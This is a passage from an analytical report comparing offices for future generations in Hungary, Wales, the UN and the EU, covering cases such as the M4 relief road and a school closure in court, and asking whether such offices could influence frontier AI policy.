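| Investigations | Opens and runs his own | Proposes them to the Commissioner and takes part |
| Constitutional Court | Can apply directly | Can propose that the Commissioner apply |
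| Harmful decisions and activities | Can seek their suspension | Not among the deputy's listed tasks |
| Subject | Mainly the right to a healthy environment | The interests of future generations, including natural resources and cultural heritage |

The deputy kept the right to see relevant documents, comment on bills and local rules, address parliamentary committees and publish opinions. He can still intervene when a court reviews an official decision about the environment. His remit became wider on paper, and Debisso and Szabó argue that it now covers the economy, education, health care and state debt. They add that he will be able to act on this broad reading only once the institution is better established.

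Fülöp resigned in 2012 because of the merger, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page by the merged office (AJBH in its Hungarian initials). Four years later, he told Lotherington that there had been an attempt to abolish the post completely, and that hundreds of civic groups, religious organisations and some political parties had helped to save it. He thought the deputy's work continued his own, but he complained that environmental authorities had lost some of their independence and that campaign groups faced a hostile political climate.

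Marcel Szabó, who succeeded him in October 2012 and became a Constitutional Court judge in 2016, defends the new structure. He and Debisso argue that many problems affect present and future people together. They cite a 2013 case in which the town of Ózd shut off public water taps because some poor families had not paid their debts, and the Commissioner and Szabó issued a joint report defending everyone's right to a minimum amount of water. They add that, as a safeguard, a Commissioner who refuses to open an investigation proposed by the deputy must explain why in the annual report to parliament, and that no Commissioner had refused by 2021.

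That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because a deputy who depends on the Commissioner may propose only what the Commissioner is likely to accept. Szabó and Debisso also had reasons to like the arrangement they describe, since Szabó had held the post and Debisso worked for the justice ministry. Bándi, whom parliament elected in February 2017, presents the merger more neutrally, as the choice of drafters who preferred one general ombudsman to several strong specialists.

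A 2025 dispute over the other deputy, who is responsible for national minorities, shows how dependence can limit what a deputy publishes. *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (M.A., 2026), an article in the newspaper Népszava, reports that the office removed from its website the deputy's opinions on segregation in church schools and on a law about protecting local identity. In June 2026 the Commissioner published his own report on essentially the same problems with the local identity law. A deputy for future generations who criticised a powerful ministry could face the same treatment, whereas the independent commissioner controlled his own publications.

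### The post after the 2026 election

Bándi's six-year term would have ended in February 2023, but he was still the deputy on 5 December 2025, when he issued a statement for World Soil Day (AJBH's *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye a talaj világnapja alkalmából* (2025)). The statement was about soil in cities, much the same subject as Fülöp's first cases.

Four months later, Hungarians voted out the government that had introduced the merger. The Tisza party won about 71 percent of the seats, enough to change the constitution (DLA Piper, *Regulatory updates from Hungary*, 2026). On election night its leader, Péter Magyar, called on several senior office-holders to resign, including the president, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the highest courts (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2026). A constitutional amendment in June aimed to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional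 Court, and Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised it for lacking due process safeguards. In August parliament elected András Baka as the new president (Hallam, *Hungary's parliament elects Orban critic as new president*, 2026).

The ombudsman's office seems to have survived these changes intact. In September 2026 Imre Juhász, still Commissioner, signed a cooperation agreement with his Ukrainian counterpart, and the deputy for minorities joined the working group it set up (Ancsy (2026), in *Együttműködési megállapodást kötött a magyar és az ukrán ombudsman*). Bándi is therefore probably still the deputy for future generations, though the announcement does not mention him. The new majority is large enough to restore an independent commissioner, but there is no sign that it has.

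### Harm that can be measured

Fülöp's office did best where the law set a limit that could be checked. Neighbours of a fibreboard factory in Mohács had complained about noise that had exceeded the legal limit for years, and his investigation led the authorities to measure it and promise action. Hungarian law banned smells absolutely, but nobody could measure them precisely, and the annual report describes conflicts over them as very difficult to resolve.

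The power to suspend a decision was similarly limited, since the decision had to look illegal. That was workable for a building in a protected water zone. Without a legal limit on risk, the power would be much less useful against the release of an AI model, even one that might have irreversible consequences.

Fülöp took up technologies whose dangers were uncertain, including genetically modified crops, the storage of radioactive waste and the expansion of a nuclear power plant in neighbouring Slovakia. On modified crops, he criticised the European Union's rules for assessing risks and for monitoring the crops once farmers were growing them. He could show that these checks were weak without settling how dangerous the crops were. His staff of lawyers and scientists was well suited to this work, and an office with AI specialists could examine a developer's safety tests in the same way.

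The office worked mainly from complaints, which made rare disasters a problem, because neighbours complain about noise every day but have less reason to report a danger they have not yet experienced. In October 2010 a reservoir of toxic red sludge burst in western Hungary and caused widespread environmental damage. Fülöp's staff went to the scene. He said their work would begin after the authorities had acted, when they would look for the faults that had made the disaster possible and could cause another.

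## Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016

Lawmakers in Israel and Hungary gave an official some power to step in when other parts of the state neglected the future. The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, instead made public bodies responsible for considering later generations and created a commissioner to help them. The office opened in 2016 and has lasted longer than Israel's Commission or Hungary's independent post.

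### The duty on public bodies

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* became law in April 2015, and most of it took effect a year later. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing from the Senedd's research service, lists the 55 bodies the Act covers. They include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire authorities and the national museum, but no private companies.

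Each body must carry out sustainable development, which the Act defines as improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales while leaving future generations able to meet their own needs. A body publishes "well-being objectives", explains how they contribute to seven national goals, and must take all reasonable steps to meet the objectives. The goals are a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, a Wales of cohesive communities, and a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language.

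The Act also sets out five "ways of working" that a body must take into account:

- long-term: balancing short-term needs against the ability to meet long-term ones
- prevention: stopping problems from occurring or getting worse
- integration: considering how an objective affects the national goals and the work of other bodies
- collaboration: working with anyone who could help to meet the objective
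- involvement: including people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area

Only the first is directly about time, and it calls for a balance without specifying how much weight the distant future should get. A council could consider its residents in 2100, decide that present needs were more urgent, and still argue that it had complied.

The Auditor General for Wales must examine each public body at least once between Senedd elections to judge whether it followed these principles when setting its objectives and taking steps to meet them. The examinations test how a body makes decisions more than whether those decisions turn out well for later generations.

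### What the Commissioner can do

Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will serve until 2030. Under the Act, the Commissioner guards the interests of future generations, encourages public bodies to think further ahead, and monitors whether they meet their objectives. The table shows how a body must respond.

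| What the Commissioner does | What the public body must do |
|---|---|
| Gives advice or promotes good practice | Nothing that obliges it to follow the advice |
| Reviews how well a body is protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs (a "section 20 review") | Supply the information the Commissioner asks for, unless another law forbids it |
| Makes a recommendation after a review | Take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless the body is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative |

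The exceptions in the last row weaken the duty considerably, because the body itself decides whether its reason is good. Walker told a Senedd inquiry that the power to review was "not a strong power" but was the strongest he had. He can't veto or delay a decision, or start a court case, as Hungary's commissioner could.

Walker's deputy compares the kinds of commissioner in Wales in the inquiry's report, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who can set legal standards and check that bodies meet them. The Children's Commissioner is a champion for one group's rights. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, the weakest type, and works more like a coach.

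Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act until 2026, told the committee that denying people legally enforceable rights against public bodies had been an "intentional policy choice". Both Jane Davidson, the former minister who championed the law, and Howe preferred changing the culture of public bodies to punishing them. Two academics warned the committee against making the commissioner too powerful. They said Israel's similar post had ended because of its power to delay legislation, though the evidence for that is weak.

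Howe conducted both reviews so far, one in 2020 of how public bodies buy goods and services and one in 2022 of the Welsh Government. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act, much as the threat of delay seems to have worked in Israel.

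The office also lacks the money for reviews. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the Commissioner receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. Because of a change in accounting rules, Walker can no longer save money from one year to pay for a review in another.

### The M4 relief road

The Commissioner's best-known campaign concerned the Welsh Government's plan for a new 23-kilometre section of the M4 motorway south of Newport, in south Wales. The road was meant to relieve congestion around the city, and BBC News (2019) put its cost at £1.4 billion. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage channels with protected wildlife sites.

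Howe opposed the route. After the final decision, she said she had warned that it was a "short-term, 20th century solution" that did not support the Act's ambitions (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). NEF Consulting's *Review of M4 Relief Road Proposal* (2021), written for her office, assesses the road against the seven goals and the five ways of working.

The Welsh Government was itself subject to the Future Generations Act while it promoted the M4 road. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that Howe arranged a meeting with officials about fundamental differences between her interpretation of the law and theirs. The law can support both interpretations because it calls for a balance among seven goals, and a motorway might make Wales more prosperous but its landscape less resilient.

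A public inquiry sat for 83 days between February 2017 and March 2018, and its inspector recommended building the proposed M4 road around Newport. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused on 4 June 2019. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019), gave two separate reasons.

The first was that the cabinet had decided on 29 April not to fund the road because of its cost, other demands on the budget and uncertainty about the government's finances. The cabinet did not dispute the inspector's finding that the road would be at least sound value for money. But Drakeford concluded that approving a road that would not be built would bring no benefits and would leave the affected landowners in prolonged uncertainty.

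Drakeford's second reason was the environment. He wrote that he would have refused the road even if it were likely to go ahead, because he gave more weight than the inspector to the damage it would do. He gave very significant weight to the harm to the Levels' wildlife and the permanent harm to their historic landscape.

The Act plays a small part in the letter. Drakeford listed the government's well-being objectives among his considerations. Near the end, in a list of other legal duties, he wrote that refusing the road would not breach the Act and that the Act did not require him to approve a scheme that would not go ahead. He did not say that the Act required him to refuse.

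Howe's campaign may have affected how heavily ministers weighed the environment, which a legal letter would not necessarily show. But the cabinet's stated reason was affordability, and other laws already protected the wildlife sites. Howe and other witnesses later told the Senedd committee that it is difficult to prove the Act caused any particular decision. The evidence supports the claim that the Act gave the road's opponents an official ally and a set of arguments, but it doesn't show that the government would have built the road without the Act.

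The conflict was only partly between generations. The government's equality assessment predicted that the road would bring moderate benefits to lone parents and people affected by poverty, so some living people lost out from the refusal. Later generations would have inherited both the motorway and permanent damage to the Levels. Many people who wanted to protect the Levels were alive and could campaign for themselves.

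### A school closure in court

Parents made the first attempt to enforce the Act in court, after Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive, a school in the Upper Afan Valley. They asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Their lawyers argued that the council had ignored the effect on the community, although cohesive communities are one of the Act's seven goals.

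A claimant needs a judge's permission to bring such a case, and Mrs Justice Lambert refused it in March 2019. According to BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, she held that the Act arguably did no more than set a high-level target, which was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and applied to a class of people rather than to individuals. Judicial review was therefore not the right way to enforce it. She also found that the council had complied with the Act, because the closure was consistent with its published objectives.

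Oldham (2019), one of the council's barristers, described the ruling more narrowly, writing that the court had assumed, in the claimant's favour, that she was entitled to bring the case. The accounts are consistent if the judge first doubted that anyone could enforce these duties in this way and then found that the claim would fail even if they could. The parents lost either way, but the broader point about enforcement matters less if the judge didn't need it to decide the case.

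The ruling is also a weak precedent because a single judge made it at an early stage of the case. Howe cited this and her limited resources as reasons for not intervening, though she said she might not agree with all of the judge's conclusions. Rhodri Williams, the parents' barrister, thought the decision showed that the law was "toothless".

The academic Caer Smyth later told the Senedd committee that the Act's duties to take account of the five ways of working and of official guidance might still be enforceable. These duties govern how a body makes decisions, and courts have long accepted challenges under similar rules on environmental assessment. But nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a decision. Food Sense Wales, a campaign group, told the committee that attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets had also failed.

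The judge's point about a class of people also matters for the unborn. The parents could name the children whose school would close, but nobody can name the people who will be born in the Afan Valley in 2080, and the non-identity problem suggests that closing the school may affect which people are born. Any duty to future people has to be a duty to a class, as in González-Ricoy's suggestion of giving rights to future persons as a group. If courts refuse to enforce such duties, the unborn are the people least likely to benefit from a law written for them, unless the Act names somebody who may sue on their behalf.

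### The first ten years

The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, reported on the Act in April 2025. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee quotes his finding that it was changing conversations, influencing longer-term planning and affecting some daily decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. He said the health system in particular had some way to go.

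Walker's own assessment, the *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), came out at the same time. It found strong support for the Act among public servants, but a mixed record on the national indicators. Direct carbon emissions fell by 27 percent between 2015 and 2021, while life expectancy and many other indicators got worse. These trends are weak evidence of the Act's effects, because Brexit, the pandemic and the rising cost of living also affected Wales in those years, and emissions might have fallen without the Act.

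The report made 50 recommendations. Hutt (2025) gave the government's first reply that July, welcoming the report and promising to consider each recommendation in more detail in the autumn. By July 2026, 50 public bodies had responded. *Cymru Can* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's briefing for the new Welsh Government, reports that 22 percent of the recommendations have been adopted and another 30 percent accepted. It also reports that all 13 public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local services, are now assessing climate risks, up from half before the report. This is some of the better evidence of influence on long-term planning, though it comes from the Commissioner's own office and doesn't show that he caused the change.

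The government refused one of Walker's most important requests, to protect prevention budgets and increase them every year. Prevention is often cut first when budgets are tight, because money that a health board spends on preventing illness in 2045 cannot treat a patient who is waiting today. Walker called the cuts "collective self-sabotage". The government replied that setting money aside for one purpose makes it harder for institutions to manage their own budgets. It also rejected the Auditor General's milder suggestions, which included helping public bodies work out how much they spend on prevention. The government was free to refuse because the legal duty to take reasonable steps applies only to recommendations that follow a section 20 review.

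This disagreement mostly concerns people who are already alive, since today's thirty-year-olds will be the patients of 2045. Much of the Commissioner's work also mostly concerns the living. His recommendations include paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, and giving everyone access to healthy local food. These could help later generations too, but they don't require a choice between the living and the unborn.

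The Senedd committee gathered evidence from May to December 2025, and nearly 350 members of the public took part. Few had heard of the Act, though most liked its aims once someone explained them. They judged it by whether public bodies listened to them and by what had happened to housing, rivers and town centres. The committee concluded that progress was mixed and that the government's rhetoric about the Act had often exceeded any change people could see.

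The committee thanked the children who joined these discussions for representing the views of future generations, but those children were already alive, and unborn people could not take part. An office that the public judges by visible results has a reason to favour measures that quickly help people alive today.

Public bodies complained about paperwork as well. Under the Act, each local services board follows a five-year cycle of assessing well-being in its area and then writing a plan. The Vale of Glamorgan council said preparing these documents takes up nearly half of each cycle. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had helped scrutinise the original bill, warned at a hearing that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, said the Act contains no obvious way to test whether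 a policy is advancing the goals.

### Proposals to strengthen the Act

Witnesses to the committee were fairly evenly divided over enforcement. Health organisations and some councils feared that penalties would replace cooperation with defensive compliance. Environmental groups thought encouragement had gone on long enough after ten years. The committee took a middle course and recommended that the next government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals.

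That would solve one of the problems in the school case, because an official could sue on behalf of people nobody can name. The other would remain if the goals are as vague as the judge thought, because a commissioner would find it as hard as the parents did to prove that a council had breached them. The new power would probably work best against a body that had skipped a step, such as considering the long term, so in Setälä's terms it could catch neglect but not misjudgement. Howe proposed a narrower power, to ask a court to act when a body fails to comply with a section 20 review. That would be easier to use, since a review could set out exactly what the body had to do.

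Ministers appoint the Commissioner and set his budget, although one of his tasks is to criticise them. The committee also suggested that the Senedd should take over both powers in time for the next appointment. But Israel's parliament had both powers and used them to end its commission. The Senedd would be an improvement on ministers only if it were less annoyed by the Commissioner's advice.

The Welsh office has so far fared better politically than the other two. Labour, which passed the Act, led every Welsh government for the office's first ten years, so the change of government after the May 2026 election was the first real test of whether the office could survive without its founders. Plaid Cymru, which took over, had promised in its manifesto to review the Act and work with the Commissioner to make sure it brings "meaningful, measurable change".

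Walker, who had asked for such a review, wants it to include a national conversation with the public. He asked the new ministers for a new response to his 50 recommendations by 1 November 2026. The Senedd committee wants draft findings by June 2027 and any changes to the law in force before the 2030 election. A review could strengthen or trim the office, but the promise to carry it out with the Commissioner is a better start than Shoham's office had when Israel's government changed in 2006.

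### What the Commissioner says about AI

Walker's strategy has five missions, and the one on the economy includes AI and food. His 2025 report concludes that the Welsh public sector "is not adequately prepared" to use AI well or manage its risks. The risks it describes are loss of privacy, discrimination against disabled people and ethnic minorities when software helps decide who gets a service, and carbon emissions from data centres. It also mentions that AI models could help by predicting extreme weather.

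The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales found that neither public bodies nor the local services boards had included AI in their well-being objectives, and that nobody was coordinating its use across the public sector. His office sits on a steering group that is writing guidance on AI and the Act. He recommended that the government set up a commission to examine how AI will affect public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and then give a clear national direction for its ethical use.

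Hutt's reply did not mention the commission. It described the government's existing principles for responsible AI, guidance for public sector employers on keeping human oversight and protecting jobs, and early work on teaching people to use AI. By January 2026 the government had an AI advisory group, according to the Senedd's *WQ98006* (2026), a minister's written answer to a question about water use. Its task is to advise on the responsible use of AI tools and their environmental effects, which covers some of what Walker had asked for. The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales* is mainly about economic growth, skills, and better services in English and Welsh.

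Walker's concerns in this part of the report are all about harms that AI is doing now or may do within a few years. In his finding on AI and his recommendation, he doesn't mention extinction, systems that escape human control or lock-in. This is partly because he advises health boards and councils, which have to decide whether to buy software that sorts patients or benefit claims, and none of them builds frontier AI. But the people these harms affect can already complain for themselves, and Wales has separate commissioners for children and older people.

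### Data centres and AI growth zones

AI also affects later generations in Wales through its use of energy and land. In November 2025 Wales gained two AI Growth Zones, areas in which the UK Government tries to speed up the building of data centres. The Welsh ministers of the time welcomed the zones. The economy minister, Rebecca Evans, said they would put Wales "at the forefront of the global AI revolution" (Welsh Government, 2025).

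Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) reports that the country's data centres had a capacity of 154 megawatts in 2024. Five planned developments, in Cardiff, Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey, would add about 1,450 megawatts, more than nine times as much. The southern zone alone could use over a gigawatt by the early 2030s, equal to 13 percent of Wales's electricity generating capacity in 2024. Data centres could produce between 0.9 and 3.4 percent of the UK's greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 to 2035.

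In return, the UK Government expects £10 billion of investment in the southern zone and about 8,400 jobs across both zones, including temporary construction work. A Scottish campaign group disputes how the government estimates such jobs. Data centres are highly automated and need few permanent staff.

This is the same conflict between generations as in climate change, and the kind of decision the Act was written for. Walker's 2025 report mentions the emissions of data centres, but it came out months before ministers announced the zones. His July 2026 briefing lists AI as a focus of his strategy but doesn't discuss the zones. The ministers' position in January 2026 was that data centre developments would continue to show how they contribute to well-being in Wales. That uses the language of the Act, but it assumes that the developments do contribute. Under the Act, the question is whether they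 contribute at all once later generations are counted.

Welsh planning policy doesn't mention data centres, so planning authorities need not give them any particular weight, for or against. A section 20 review could examine how ministers and councils are weighing data centres' long-term costs. Walker said in February 2026 that he would announce his next review after the election, once the new government had published its programme.

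### What Wales can decide

The Senedd may legislate on any subject that the Government of Wales Act 2006 does not reserve to the UK Parliament, so planning, health, education and local government are largely matters for Wales. The Act does not list AI as a reserved subject, but it reserves much of what a law on AI companies would cover, including national security, data protection, product safety and liability, intellectual property, and telecommunications and internet services. It also reserves most employment law, which limits what Wales can do for workers whom AI replaces.

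Westminster would therefore probably have to set any rules on how companies train or release frontier models, and create any office to speak for future generations across the whole UK. Wales does control how its own public services use AI. It could influence suppliers through what it buys, because a newer Welsh law will require companies that sell to the public sector to act in line with the Act's goals.

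The Act lets the Commissioner raise more distant dangers. He can carry out research at any time. Ministers must also publish a report on likely future trends within a year of each election, so the next is due by May 2027. The Commissioner must take the trends report into account in his own next report, which he plans for 2029, and local services boards must refer to it in their assessments. The 2021 trends report covered AI as both an opportunity and a challenge.

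If the new edition included the risk of depending on AI systems that nobody can replace, the Commissioner could ask each health board and council whether its staff could still run essential services without those systems. As in the security charter example, keeping that ability would look wasteful until people needed it, so a public body facing budget cuts is unlikely to pay for it unless someone keeps asking about it.

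## The United Nations envoy and the European Union strategy

A national commissioner represents one country's future generations, but a frontier AI model released in California could affect future generations everywhere. The United Nations and the European Union have both tried to represent future generations above the national level, drawing partly on Wales's example. The UN has made promises to future generations but has no official to speak for them. The EU has a commissioner, but the commissioner's work mostly concerns people already alive.

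### What governments promised in 2024

World leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations at a UN summit in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement. In *Future Generations in Global Governance*, Daniella Tilbury (2026), Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, describes the Declaration as the first agreement between governments to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. It is a set of pledges rather than a treaty, so each government decides how to keep them.

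Its clauses on technology are short. In the United Nations text, governments promise to promote the "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology, and to reduce the risks of new technologies through good governance at all levels. Both clauses also deal with narrowing the digital gap between rich and poor countries. Neither they nor the rest of the Declaration mention AI, human extinction or lock-in. (The Pact's other annex, the Global Digital Compact, covers AI.)

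The diplomats had considered a stronger call for "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy technology" in an earlier United Nations draft. That wording applied to the technology itself, while the final version concerns how people use it. This matters for frontier AI because a model that escapes its developer's control could do great harm even if its customers use it responsibly. A United Nations policy brief had gone further, listing new technologies alongside climate change and conflict among the developments that could threaten the survival of future generations.

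### An envoy nobody has appointed

Nobody has ever held the post of UN Special Envoy for Future Generations, though people sometimes describe the envoy as an existing official. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the post in 2021, according to Adam Day's October 2025 article for the United Nations University, *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. In the Declaration, governments "take note" of the proposal, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

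The mistake is easy to make because UN officials repeatedly announced plans to appoint the envoy. A few weeks after the summit, the UN's policy chief, Guy Ryder, said the appointment would happen "in the coming weeks". In March 2025, Guterres said he would appoint the envoy later that year (UN Geneva, 2025).

Funding was already in doubt by then. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reported that in December 2024 the UN's budget committee had approved only $2.9 million of the $8.5 million Guterres requested to start carrying out the Pact. According to a UN budget document, his plans for the 2026 budget at first included regular funding for the envoy's office. In June 2025 a budget committee of member states refused to create the post, and Guterres's revised budget left it out.

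The UN nevertheless finished the envoy's terms of reference and a budget proposal, both due by the end of July 2025, according to *Paragraph 32(a)*, its web page tracking the promise. The page lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" until member states decide otherwise, because of the UN's finances and a reform programme called UN80.

The envoy's job would be to help governments carry out the Declaration and to argue for long-term policies, at least until the rest of the UN does so routinely. The tracker mentions no power to investigate, delay a decision or go to court. Day, who wants the post filled, accepts that an envoy could not force governments to be more ambitious. Other supporters worry that the job would be symbolic. WFM Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*, a campaign group's article, warns that governments that dislike scrutiny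 will resist giving the envoy real authority. It also doubts that an envoy could hold powerful countries or multinational corporations to account, which the job would require if it covered frontier AI.

Day calls the refusal a mistake and argues that an envoy could help the UN choose what to cut. The UN80 reforms aim to reduce spending by about 20 percent, largely because the United States withdrew funding. Day points out that cutting disaster response would save money now, while the cost of disasters is already rising into the trillions of dollars. But the budget committee's position also has some merit, because an organisation that is abolishing jobs can only pay for a new envoy by taking money from something else, possibly from aid to people who need it now.

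In the autumn of 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a working group, co-chaired by Jamaica and New Zealand, on how the UN creates and reviews mandates, the thousands of tasks that member states have given it. The group was not set up to negotiate over the envoy. The Assembly adopted a resolution on mandates on 31 March 2026. Tilbury, writing that summer, found that none of this had led to the envoy's appointment.

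Prospects for the envoy post were no better at the end of 2026. In October, Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, $40.8 million less than in 2026, that would abolish or downgrade more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He leaves office on 31 December, and in early December the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor (ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026)). The next secretary-general will inherit a finished job description for the envoy but no money for the post, and may not want an envoy at all.

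Some less visible work has continued. The UN planned a network of staff across its agencies to promote long-term thinking, with a first meeting in early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a group of governments to push for its implementation. Member states will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting in 2028, using a report from the secretary-general. Without an envoy, the secretary-general's office will be reporting on promises that the secretary-general is supposed to help carry out.

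### Glenn Micallef and the EU strategy

The European Commission proposes the EU's laws and is run by 27 commissioners, one from each member state. Since late 2024 one of them, Glenn Micallef of Malta, has been responsible for "Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked him for a strategy to ensure that EU law-making respects the interests of present and future generations. A panel of 150 randomly selected citizens made 24 recommendations. The Commission then adopted the strategy on 5 March 2026 (European Commission, *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, 2026).

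Unlike the commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales, Micallef belongs to the body whose decisions he is meant to influence. He can object before a bill exists, whereas Shoham usually had to wait until one reached the Knesset. But European commissioners decide together and are expected to defend the result in public, so he can't attack a Commission proposal as Fülöp attacked Hungarian government projects.

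The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* contains 15 actions: six on policymaking, six on opportunities and three on places. The Commission promises, for example, to publish a guide to long-term planning for civil servants, organise a forum on demographic change, and support a sports award for activities that bring generations together. None of the 15 creates an office or promises a new law. The Commission praises Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, which audits government departments to check that their policies don't harm future citizens, but doesn't propose a European equivalent.

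By a rough count, nine of the 15 actions are about relations between age groups alive today. The other six might benefit people not yet born, mainly by improving forecasts and research.

The strategy is a communication, a document the Commission uses to announce policy, and has no legal force over the governments and companies that would have to change their behaviour. The Commission "invites" the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to consider future generations in their work, and encourages member states to do the same. The law it cites is binding but vague. The EU's founding treaty requires the Union to promote solidarity between generations, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights links the enjoyment of rights to responsibility towards future generations.

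Tilbury contrasts the UN's delays with the EU, which produced a strategy, a named commissioner and a way to check progress within eighteen months of the summit. The EU has moved faster, but it deserves a little less credit than the comparison suggests, because the UN's member states refused to pay for a new official while the Commission gave an existing type of post a new title. Much of the strategy also describes programmes the EU already runs, from student exchanges to farm subsidies.

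### The youth check and the fairness index

The youth check is the action most likely to affect legislation. For the check, the Commission examines how the main proposals in its yearly work programme might affect young people and holds discussions with them. Tilbury writes that the strategy makes the check part of the EU's formal rules for preparing laws, but the Commission promises only to "continue" applying it.

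The check could be useful for AI policy. An official assessing a plan to speed up the use of AI in offices would have to consider how it would affect graduates looking for their first job, who already seem to be losing out in the United States. But the check doesn't require the official to consider people born in 2080.

The Intergenerational Fairness Index would compare the opportunities of living generations and track them over time. The Commission hasn't said which statistics it will use. It could, for example, compare the shares of people born in 1960 and in 1995 who owned a home at thirty. If each generation started adult life worse off than the last, people alive now would have grounds for complaint, and it would also be a warning that later generations may fare worse.

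Such an index is much better at detecting a gradual decline than a rare disaster. If AI had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, home ownership, wages and life expectancy could all keep rising until the year it happened, and the index would improve with them. Fülöp's office, which relied on complaints, had a similar difficulty with rare disasters.

By the summer of 2026 the Commission had not finished the index. It had also promised several events for that year, including a European Youth Week on solidarity and fairness, but even successful events would be weak evidence of change. A new EU youth strategy is due in March 2027. The Commission will report on its progress in early 2028, in time for the UN's review.

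### What the EU strategy covers on AI

The Commission mostly presents AI as an opportunity. It expects AI to improve people's well-being, support European science and make the economy more competitive, provided that people of all ages can learn to use it. Its main concern is work. It warns that young people face less certain careers and that inequality could grow if governments manage the change badly. It refers in a footnote to the EU's AI Act, which does bind companies, for rules on the technology itself.

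The strategy does not discuss extinction, the concentration of power or AI systems that escape human control. It is much more specific about climate change. The Commission estimates that failing to act on climate would cost the EU at least 7 percent of its GDP by the end of the century, but it gives no estimate of the cost of neglecting AI risk.

The citizens' panel seems to have wanted more. In a footnote beneath a passage about access to digital technology, the Commission says the panel stressed the need to set boundaries on AI to reduce its risks.

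The strategy's one action specifically about AI policy is to ask the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, for recommendations on "Fair Digital Futures, AI and Digital Public Goods". The request is broad enough that the group could address risks to people not yet born, which the strategy left out. The Commission would not have to follow the group's advice.

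### Young people as stand-ins for the unborn

In their texts, the UN and EU both recognise that some of the people they want to protect have not been born. The UN defines future generations as people who do not yet exist. But in the Declaration's clause on population, governments promise to consider the interests of "present and future generations, including children and youth", which leaves it unclear which group the children belong to. Another clause calls for disabled people of present and future generations to take an active part in decisions, but people who do not yet exist cannot take part.

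In the EU strategy, the Commission writes that "those most affected by decisions with long-term impact" should have a say, but then explains this as giving young people a chance to contribute, which leaves out people not yet born. Guterres likewise announced the UN envoy in March 2025 while discussing what the UN was doing for young people. Day suggests that the envoy could act as an ombudsperson for small countries and the young, who have little say at the UN. Both groups have good reasons to want an advocate, but representing people alive today could easily take up all of the envoy's time.

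Young people could arguably represent the unborn. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reports that the Maastricht Principles, a document by legal experts on the rights of future generations, describe children and youth as "closest in time to generations still to come". Young people will see more of the consequences of today's decisions than anyone else now alive, and unlike the unborn they can say what they want.

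How well young people can stand in for future generations depends on the decision. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, a healthy twenty-year-old has no reason to hurry, and the unborn would want an even longer wait, so a youth delegate who argued for delay would serve both groups. Young people are a worse proxy when a decision risks lock-in. In the security charter example, the first generation's wages double and most of its voters get rules they like, so the charter would probably have passed a youth check in its founding year, even though it harmed the grandchildren of that year's twenty-year-olds.

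There is also little evidence that young people care more about later generations than their elders do. In the small Japanese voting experiment with festival visitors, older participants were more likely than younger ones to favour the future. The UN's own High-Level Committee on Programmes has also warned against burdening young people with speaking for their descendants.

Treating the two groups as one also makes it hard to tell whether an office is doing its job. If Micallef helped young Europeans find cheaper housing, that would benefit people who can vote and campaign, and the Commission could count it as a success for intergenerational fairness even if he had never raised the interests of people not yet born. The Commission could make this easier to see by adding a separate question to the youth check about how a proposal would affect people born after it takes effect and whether they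 could still reverse it.

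## Could such an office affect a decision by a frontier AI company?

The UN never appointed its envoy, and the EU's commissioner mostly works on relations between age groups alive today. The best evidence of what an office for future generations could do about an AI company therefore comes from Israel, Hungary and Wales.

### The three offices compared

| | Israel | Hungary (independent office) | Wales |
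|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Twelve, including science and technology, but not defence | The environment, read broadly | Everything the listed public bodies do |
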